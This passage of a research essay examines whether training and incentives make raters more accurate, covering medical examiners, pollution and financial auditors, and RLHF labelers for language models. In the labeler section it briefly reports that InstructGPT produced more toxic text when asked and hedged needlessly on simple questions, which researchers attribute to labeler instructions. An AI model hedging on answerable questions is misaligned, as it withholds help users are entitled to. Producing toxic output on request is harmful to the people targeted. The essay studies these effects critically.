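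The physicians' confidence did rise, from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale, across everyone who eventually attended, including 21 physicians outside the randomized comparison. Police investigators trained to detect lies were also more confident without being more accurate, although the physicians' confidence ratings had no untrained group for comparison.

Agreement about live encounters also rose, from 0.18 in the year before the workshop to 0.34 in the year after. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the workshop helped, because the physicians on the waiting list had improved on the videotapes without any workshop.

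Kogan, Dine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment*, had more success with a longer program that combined in-person training with online lessons spread over time. They randomized 94 physicians, of whom 77 finished. Each watched ten scripted encounters and judged how much supervision the trainee would need. Trained physicians chose the correct level 58% of the time, compared with 50% for the control group.

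Trained physicians also wrote more specific comments, with an average of 6.1 accurate observations, compared with 4.3 in the control group. But they made more inaccurate observations too, 3.5 compared with 2.4, so about 64% of observations were accurate in both groups. Kogan and colleagues say that "inappropriate stringency" reduced the training's benefit to the comments.

The trial by Yeates and colleagues was larger, with 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools. The exam they rated has students perform a series of clinical tasks, and the trial used one of these, discussing asthma treatment with a patient. For about 35 minutes, the trained examiners rated videos of two students doing this task, read an expert panel's agreed scores and the reasons for them, and discussed any differences. They then rated two new students on the same task. The control group rated the new students first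 and saw the examples afterward.

Overall, the trained examiners' scores were no less varied and no closer to the panel's. The difference was in how many examiners failed a student whom the panel thought should narrowly fail. If failing a student counts as a "yes", the percentages also give d' and c:

| Group | Failed the weak student | Failed the good student | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (84 examiners) | 21% | 6% | 0.77 | 1.18 |
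| Trained (87 examiners) | 37% | 11% | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Yeates and colleagues emphasize that training made examiners more accurate about the weak student. Judging from the table, most of this improvement seems to have come from a greater willingness to fail people. The number of examiners who failed the good student also rose from five to ten, though this could be due to chance, and d', which measures how well examiners distinguished the two students, barely changed.

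It is also doubtful that the weak student should have failed. On a scale from 6 to 27, the panel's 11 senior examiners gave that performance between 10 and 21 points, with an average of 15. The 171 examiners gave it an average of 18.3, and most passed the student. Yeates and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's verdict is open to debate. If most of the 171 examiners were right, the training moved people toward the wrong verdict.

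Training also made examiners stricter in other medical trials. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies and found that training had inconsistent effects on agreement and accuracy. In one study, physicians who took a 90-minute course were stricter than untrained physicians but no more accurate. In another, raters in Tanzania often mistook excellent performances for average ones after three days of training.

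A medical school might want strict examiners because an incompetent doctor can harm patients. But it could get much the same effect by raising the pass mark, which would apply equally to every student.

### Why students gained more than physicians

The most likely reason for the difference is that students had more to learn. At the three universities, between 60% and 77% of them had never rated anyone's performance. A student who doesn't clearly understand what "confrontation" means on a rating form can improve quickly by hearing a definition and seeing an example. A physician who has supervised trainees for ten years may reject the panel's standard for good reasons or just out of habit.

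Results within the medical trials support this explanation. Kogan and colleagues concluded that physicians who were initially less skilled at rating might benefit most. Thampy and colleagues describe an experiment with 36 physical therapists in which frame-of-reference training improved accuracy for at least a month, except among those who were already accurate.

The laboratory tasks may also have been easier. Researchers chose the two executives' videos partly because the videos showed clear examples of good and bad behavior, and Borman's actors followed scripts written to portray particular levels of performance. A student on the border between passing and failing does some things well and others badly, and even experts disagree about how to weigh them. Training based on clear examples may not help much with such cases.

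Forgetting is a less convincing explanation, although the physicians at the Mayo Clinic made their ratings four weeks after the course and students in the laboratory usually made theirs right after it. The British examiners rated the new students almost immediately and still showed no overall gain, and the physical therapists' improvement lasted a month.

Some trials were too small to detect an effect reliably. Ten of the 14 studies reviewed by Vergis and colleagues found no effect, but only two had calculated how many raters they would need, and one of those failed to recruit enough. Even if the Mayo Clinic's workshop had raised accuracy by the full 0.83 standard deviations found in the laboratory, a comparison of 31 physicians would have missed the gain about four times in ten. The British trial would almost certainly have detected a gain of that size, so small samples can't explain all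 the disappointing results.

Some medical educators doubt that raters should agree. *'Rater training' re-imagined for work-based assessment in medical education* (2023) argues that the traditional goals of agreement and accuracy may fit poorly with newer research on assessment. Thampy and colleagues say it is unresolved whether training should lead examiners to the same score or to the same way of reasoning. For example, one physician might notice that a trainee ignored the patient's fears, and another that the trainee got the dose wrong. Both would be right, and the medical school would learn more from their different scores than if both had given the same score as the panel.

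## Auditors chosen and paid by those they audit

In most industries, the company under audit picks the auditor and pays the fee, so auditors often gain from being wrong, whereas an examiner usually gains nothing by giving a medical student the wrong mark. When an audit misses a fault, the auditor may have been unable to see it or may have had a reason not to report it. Training can help auditors who don't know what to look for, but it is much less likely to help those who expect to lose a client by reporting a fault.

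Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. From outside, it is hard to tell whether the managers unlocked the exits for the visit, the auditors didn't check them, or the auditors saw the locks and kept quiet.

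### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' motives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an annual audit. The plant hires an audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the system is strict. The four members of each audit team need degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertifies the team every two years. A firm may audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certification.

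In practice, hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

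The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system and randomly assigned an auditor to each. A central fund paid these auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

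The colleges' readings served as the measure of true emissions. Their staff tested for the same pollutants in the same places and by the same methods as the auditors, but the plants were not their clients. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no warning that anyone would check.

| | Auditors | Colleges |
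|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, new system | 39% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, old system | 85% | 56% |
| All readings within the limit, new system | 67% | 62% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, the colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit for dust, while the auditors reported that only 7% did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was really over the limit, they caught about one violator in eight.

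The colleges' readings did not bunch below the limit as the auditors' did, which counts against two innocent explanations: that plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, and that the regulator set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. Advance notice of audits also can't explain much of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges'. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their filters properly that day, which would make an honest auditor's readings lower than the colleges'. But plants under the new system had the same notice, and their gap was only about a fifth as large.

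About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, since the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

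In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for Gujarat's environmental auditors, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

### How much of the error was lack of skill

The gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' on compliance shrank by about 80%, although nobody in the experiment taught the auditors to measure pollution better. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and comparisons within the same firm gave similar results, so the change wasn't simply due to better auditors moving to the new system. These firms presumably had the skill to report violations under either system.

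The pattern of the errors also suggests that lack of skill was not the cause. Unskilled auditors should get readings that are too high about as often as readings that are too low, but three quarters of the dust readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit.

But the experiment does not show that the auditors were skilled. The table compares overall shares, so wrongly clearing one plant cancels out wrongly accusing another, and auditors under the new system could still have made many such mistakes. Better incentives removed most of the bias toward reporting compliance, but training might still have reduced any remaining random error.

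Some of the false reports may have come from auditors who never took samples and so didn't know whether the plant was in violation. The flat fee let auditors afford to take the samples, and random assignment kept plants from dropping an auditor for reporting the results.

Plants under the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus may have helped, since reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when the bonus began. But the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the new system at once, so something else that changed that year could be responsible. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would have worked well separately. Repeat measurements would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and without any checks an auditor could take a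 higher fee and keep inventing readings.

### Taking a client's side without noticing

An auditor who invents a pollution reading presumably knows it. Financial auditors often have to make less clear-cut judgments, such as whether a client has reasonably valued an asset that rarely trades. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) argues that psychological research shows auditors cannot be impartial under their usual arrangements with clients.

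*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can set aside a client's interest when they try. The 112 participants worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents first gave advice that both the buyer and the seller could see. They were then told to be as impartial as they could and to give the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. Agents earned an extra $3 if this estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

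The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had the same documents and differed in whom they worked for, so this gap is evidence of bias whether or not the professors were right. In a later experiment with another 112 people, agents received a fixed fee, so they gained nothing from a good deal for their client. Their private estimates still averaged $16.5 million on the seller's side and $11.3 million on the buyer's.

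Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias. The experiments can't show whether it reduced the bias, because every agent was eligible for the bonus. A bonus larger than $3 might have worked better.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated by how much. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Correcting for the bias they admitted to would have closed only $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two sides. The agents also overestimated their accuracy. In the later experiment, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right.

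The cause of the bias is less clear. Agents were about equally biased whether they earned a flat fee, a share of the gains or the chance of future business. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference. Getting to know the client personally had no significant effect either. The agents had also advised their client before making the private estimate, so the bias may have come from arguing for a side rather than merely belonging to it.

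Moore and colleagues also gave five accounting problems to 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. The researchers asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second 21%. The experiment shows that the choice of client affected auditors' judgments, but it did not measure their accuracy, because the researchers had deliberately picked problems that accounting rules did not settle.

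### The dispute over reform

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most auditors who approve bad accounts are not knowingly corrupt. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, many auditors hope to work for a client one day, and by 1999 services other than auditing brought in 70% of the major firms' profits. Auditors also usually approve or reject figures the client has prepared, and people are more willing to accept a biased proposal than to make one.

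They suggest that auditors slide into misconduct gradually. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. When the client goes slightly further the next year, objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision, so the auditor lets that pass too. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done. If this is right, investigators who search for a memo proving corrupt intent will usually find nothing, because nobody set out to break the rules.

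This account is a hypothesis, which the authors offer partly to explain why the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. But they also report that Andersen had an internal group that was meant to hold its auditors to high standards, and that the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. So Andersen did not lack expertise, and at least by that stage some people in the firm had heard the objections.

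In 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect audit firms and limited the consulting they could sell to audit clients. Moore and colleagues considered this inadequate. For example, the act makes the lead partner on an audit rotate every five years but lets the company keep the same audit firm. Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, objected that Moore and colleagues had given too little weight to how the reforms changed clients' and auditors' incentives, and called for more research on the effects. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier than further reform.

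Nelson had a point about the evidence. The 2006 article concedes that only indirect evidence shows that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse, and that studies disagree about whether consulting fees bias auditors. Coffee (2019), a law professor, wrote that bans on consulting are useful but may have reached diminishing returns.

Requiring auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest is a milder reform, but it can backfire. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016), in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, ran an experiment with experienced professional valuators. When the conflict favored the current client, disclosing it made the valuators' estimates lean further toward that client.

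The Gujarat experiment later gave direct evidence that changing how auditors are hired, paid and checked can make them more truthful. It doesn't show how biased American financial audits are, because the Gujarat auditors worked in a market where fabrication was common and oversight was weak. The same changes would also be harder to apply to financial audits, because an auditor needs time to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year might suit such cases better.

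### Training, experience and familiarity

Short and colleagues studied what training adds when auditors face these pressures. They obtained records of 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The audits checked whether factories that supplied multinational brands followed rules on issues including child labor, wages, working hours and fire safety. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

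| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The team's most trained member has taken one more course | +0.14 |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | −0.6 |

The auditing company's own courses taught specific skills, such as interpreting a country's labor laws or spotting a doctored payroll. A team whose most trained member had taken seven more courses would record about one more violation. Having the factory pay for the audit was associated with fewer recorded violations, a drop that about four more courses would offset.

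Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not record significantly more violations, and neither did teams trained by the brands. More experienced teams recorded more, though each additional year added less than the one before.

Auditors were not randomly assigned to factories. The analysis compares audits of the same factory and adjusts for the auditors' age and experience, which makes it better than a simple comparison of trained and untrained auditors. The company also told the researchers that it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. Still, a brand worried about a factory might have asked for a stronger team.

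A bigger problem is that nobody repeated the inspections, so the study measured how many violations auditors recorded, not how accurate they were. An auditor who has learned to spot a doctored payroll probably finds real violations that others miss. But an auditor who has learned to write up every unmarked aisle would also record more violations, and the count would look the same. Likewise, an auditor who returns to a factory may record fewer violations because they go easy on managers they know, or because they have learned which apparent violations are harmless. Short, Toffel and Hugill wrote in *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of their results, that highly trained auditors conduct the most stringent audits. That describes the evidence better than the 2016 article, which treats a higher count as a sign of better quality.

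In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges' readings showed that the additional violations auditors reported made their overall figures more accurate. If the researchers had counted only violations, they could not have ruled out that the new system had made auditors too harsh.

### Teaching auditors to be skeptical

Financial auditors are supposed to exercise *professional skepticism*, which means questioning what the client tells them and looking for evidence against it. A course in skepticism might help them recognize false accounts, or it might just make them more likely to reject any account, as some lie-detection training made people more likely to call others liars. To find out which, researchers have to test auditors on sound accounts as well as false ones.

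More suspicion does not necessarily remove a lean toward the client. The professional auditors in the 2010 experiments had good reason to be wary. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. They rejected the proposed accounting nearly three quarters of the time, though partly because the researchers had written the cases to push the limits of the rules. They were still more lenient when they imagined working for the company. Without a less suspicious group for comparison, the experiment can't show whether their wariness reduced the bias.

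A course could also warn auditors that working for a client will bias them. The agents who valued E-Settle already knew this in a general way and still corrected too little. To correct properly, auditors would need to know the size of their own bias. They can rarely learn this on the job because they have no independent valuation of the same assets, such as one from a panel of professors, to compare with their own.

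Changing whom auditors answer to may therefore help more than telling them to be skeptical. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, which found that auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favorable report than those who felt accountable to others in their firm. The 2006 article recommends review by people whom auditors respect but whose opinions they can't easily guess, so that auditors can't tailor their answers to the reviewer. It also calls for legal protection for the reviewers, because Andersen's leaders had been free to ignore the firm's own reviewers.

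## Labelers who rank the answers of language models

OpenAI calls the people who judge its language models' answers labelers. They rank two or more answers to the same request, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model toward the answers they prefer. The company that develops the model usually also chooses, instructs and pays the labelers. An auditor in that position could not give investors an independent opinion. The arrangement is easier to defend for labelers, because a company has some right to decide how its own product behaves.

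### Summaries that satisfied the researchers

In a 2019 project by Ziegler and others, a model learned to write summaries that the labelers liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor. The labelers favored summaries that copied text from the original. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted to avoid this mismatch when they trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. They aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they could not compare enough summaries themselves.

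The researchers first compared many summaries, discussed their disagreements with a few labelers, and drafted instructions. New labelers then took paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they saw right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. Labelers could ask about hard cases in a chat room, come to office hours, and occasionally discuss disagreements on a video call. This process is much like frame-of-reference training for managers, with the researchers' choices in place of the experts' "true scores".

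The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They gave no firm rules for trading one quality off against another. Labelers were supposed to learn how to do this "through practice and feedback on our website".

Before seeing the original post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This step relied less on the researchers' taste than other steps did, and it brought out ambiguities that labelers might have missed if they had read the post first.

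On the comparisons that the researchers had labeled most often, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have alerted them to details they had overlooked or led them to adopt the same preferences.

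The labelers' mistakes seem to have been fairly independent. Any two labelers agreed on 72% of pairs. If all pairs were equally hard and all mistakes independent, each labeler would have been right about 83% of the time, and a majority vote of three labelers should have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues found that it rose to 77%. But this calculation counts whatever answer people with this training tend to give as right, even if it is a mistake they share.

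The model's summaries also grew longer. After the researchers controlled for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than before. Conciseness was fifth on the researchers' list of six qualities, which may have encouraged labelers to favor detail. The researchers call the balance between length and coverage an arbitrary decision, so a longer summary isn't necessarily worse.

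### The instructions for InstructGPT

Two years later, OpenAI used a similar procedure for requests of almost any kind. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was better at doing what users asked.

In a screening test, applicants flagged sensitive text, such as violent or political passages, and ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers compared both sets of judgments with their own and looked for at least 75% agreement, though they did not apply this cutoff strictly. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers graded, and reported the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

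The researchers asked labelers to consider whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. Labelers had to put helpfulness first when supplying training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers did not prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness during training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work.

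Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about a coworker. One answer is a funny, cruel joke, and the other is a polite refusal. A conscientious labeler would probably prefer the joke under the first set of instructions and the refusal under the second. Two labelers following different instructions could therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

The final instructions also made an exception: labelers could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

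InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did. Labels that put helpfulness first would be expected to have this effect, but the researchers did not train a second model on labels with the opposite priority, so it is unclear how much the instruction to labelers contributed.

Another instruction may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one doesn't know. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect that labelers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model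 had learned to do the same, but they did not test this either. If they are right, more agreement among labelers would not have helped, because the labelers who followed the instruction most faithfully would have contributed most to the problem.

The researchers stopped asking labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to guess too much about how someone would use it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violence or insulted a protected group.

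All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Even so, labelers disagreed with each other about more than a quarter of the comparisons.

### Labelers who had supplied no training data

A model trained on the choices of 40 people might learn their quirks. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors, without a screening test, and used none of their labels for training. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did.

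The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted the preferences of labelers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. So most of what the reward models learned was shared by the labelers in general.

Labelers may share preferences only because they all followed the same instructions. To check this, the researchers would have had to give similar labelers different instructions and compare the resulting models. They say the effect of different instructions needs more study.

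The unscreened labelers agreed with one another 77% of the time, and the screened labelers 73% of the time. Screening did not produce a group that agreed unusually often, though it may have had other benefits, such as finding people who noticed harmful text.

The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. For this reason, they say that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They don't claim that they, their labelers or OpenAI's customers are the right people to decide how a model should behave.

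### Anthropic's lighter instructions

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but did tell them that lying isn't helpful.

They looked at the workers who had produced the most data and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied messages to the model. They did not select workers for agreement with anyone. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, but did not test this beforehand. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

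About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data at the time of this selection. When the researchers later compared workers' choices with their own, they found about 63% agreement, which they considered poor. At OpenAI, such a figure would have meant that labelers were failing at their job, but it is harder to interpret when workers have been asked for their own opinions. Some workers may have been careless, some may have had a different idea of helpfulness, and on some comparisons the researchers may have been wrong.

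Workers clearly made at least one kind of mistake, which was that they often preferred answers containing broken web links. They could have found this out by clicking, but the researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Being free to use their own judgment did not help workers with facts they had not looked up.

Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and the choice of question greatly affected the results. A reward model trained mainly to recognize one quality did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one.

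Workers also seem to agree more when they answer separate questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), they agreed 69% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 67% of the time about which was safer, but only 62% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. A single question makes each worker weigh safety against helpfulness, and workers disagree about the balance. Separate questions leave that balance for the developers to choose when they train the model.

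### Three roles for labelers

OpenAI and Anthropic were asking their workers to do different jobs. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers. They can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority. In the third role, their choice counts because of whom they represent, much as a legislature's vote counts even for people who think it mistaken.

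Each role calls for different people, questions and checks:

| Role | Whom to select | A suitable question | Is agreement among labelers a good sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to choose as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes |
| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes |
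| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not necessarily |
| Hold authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to write this? | Not necessarily |

Gold labels written by the designers suit the first role, in which labelers apply company policy, because the company can reasonably correct a labeler who gets the policy wrong. For factual questions, gold labels are a fair test only when someone has verified the answers independently. Gold labels make little sense for the other roles, since the designers' opinion doesn't measure public opinion, and representatives who must agree with the designers have no authority.

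Coyne places the labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT project in the first role, copying researchers, and Anthropic's in the second, providing evidence. Neither group fits perfectly. OpenAI asked applicants which cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about, which would be more useful for gathering evidence than for copying researchers. Coyne also criticizes Anthropic for discussing hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which would make their judgments less independent. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems, so this criticism may be mistaken.

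Labelers may not know which role they have. An instruction to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves unclear whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own, so different labelers may apply different standards. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why labelers agree so little.

The designers' wishes can complicate the distinction. If they want the model to give correct medication doses, a labeler who extends their judgment should follow the evidence rather than the designers' guess about a dose. Rejecting pharmacists for disagreeing with the designers would then defeat the designers' purpose.

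### How screening removes independent evidence

A simple example shows what goes wrong when a company wants evidence but screens for agreement. Suppose there is a correct answer to each of a set of two-way comparisons, and the designers get 80% of them right. Four people apply for the job:

| Applicant | Correct | Agrees with the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks exactly like the designers | 80% | 100% |
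| Equally accurate, with independent mistakes | 80% | 68% |
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |

A 75% cutoff usefully rejects the guesser, but it also rejects the independent applicant, who is just as accurate as the one with a perfect score. If the designers were right only 70% of the time, the cutoff would even reject an applicant who is always right.

The loss grows when the company combines several opinions, because a majority vote only corrects mistakes that labelers make independently. If five independent labelers were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right about 94% of the time. The majority of five labelers who think exactly like the designers would still be right only 80% of the time.

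Real applicants fall somewhere between these types, because some comparisons are hard for everyone. If the designers' preference is the standard, as it was for OpenAI's summaries, the first applicant is the best one. Yet even for those summaries, strict screening showed no clear benefit. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the data from the labelers who agreed with them least, the reward model did not improve. It was also better to include labels that people had given with little confidence than to omit them.

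### Guidelines, search engines and AI help

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared labelers' work with and without extra help. The project built reward models for the company Skywork AI from public collections of paired answers. Many of the existing labels seem to have been poor. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the reward model the team had started with.

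The same people labeled three similar sets of pairs of answers under different conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, what a good answer would contain, and how to judge that particular pair.

In the third condition, labelers followed the project's full protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any computer code. They could also consult other AI models but could not leave the decision to them. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of labels and compared its average benchmark score with that of the starting model:

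| What labelers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes and a guideline for each pair as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points could therefore come entirely from differences between the sets, and the additional 0.7 points from the guidelines are only slightly more than those differences could produce. The further 2.1 points from the full protocol are much harder to explain this way, though practice may have contributed if labelers used that protocol last.

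The tools probably helped because they gave labelers new evidence. A labeler who is told to prefer the answer with correct facts still has to know which answer that is, and can find out by searching. The airport agents who questioned passengers had a similar advantage over those who watched for suspicious behavior. However, the full protocol also included more detailed principles for each kind of task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

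AI help alone does not seem to explain the gain. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues had language models check the labels without humans, and the score rose by only 0.1 points. Labelers and AI tools together may have caught mistakes that neither would have caught alone.

The benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the answer that their makers count as better. For math and code, someone can verify which answer is correct, so a higher score is good evidence of accuracy. Other parts of the benchmarks record which answer people preferred, so a higher score means closer agreement with a different group of labelers. The average in the table mixes the two kinds of score, and it can't show whether a guideline about politeness or politics was good.

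High scores may not carry over to other tests either. Liu and colleagues found that as reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on the most popular benchmark, their scores on other benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed about the same.

### Labelers who disagree with themselves

Coyne's three roles all assume that a labeler's answer is meaningful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often may not be, because people answer questions they have no opinion about or make up an opinion on the spot. In one public dataset, the same person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

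Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in judgments of harm, using data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about the weather as an example of 0 and a request for help trafficking children as an example of 100, and told people to rely on their own values for ratings in between. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

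They also report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The details suggest a smaller effect. In simulations that drew five people at a time, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported figure may be the sum of these two comparisons, since 28 of 150 is just under 18.7%.

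Even 11% would matter to a company that filters its data this way. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, on which a majority is easy to overturn, so a dataset with more clear-cut requests would probably show fewer changes.

It is also doubtful that the removed annotators were unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues called people inconsistent if their ratings of requests on the same theme varied a lot compared with random selections of their other ratings. But Li and colleagues had written the requests to range from harmless to dangerous. By this measure, someone who sensibly gives a low rating to a question about how a poison works and a high rating to a request for help using it will look inconsistent, while someone who rates every mention of poison at 90 will look reliable.

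The more consistent half of the labelers rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half therefore raises the average rating by roughly 6 or 7 points. In signal detection terms, the filter moves the response criterion. The data don't show whether it also improves sensitivity, because there is no independent record of which requests were harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

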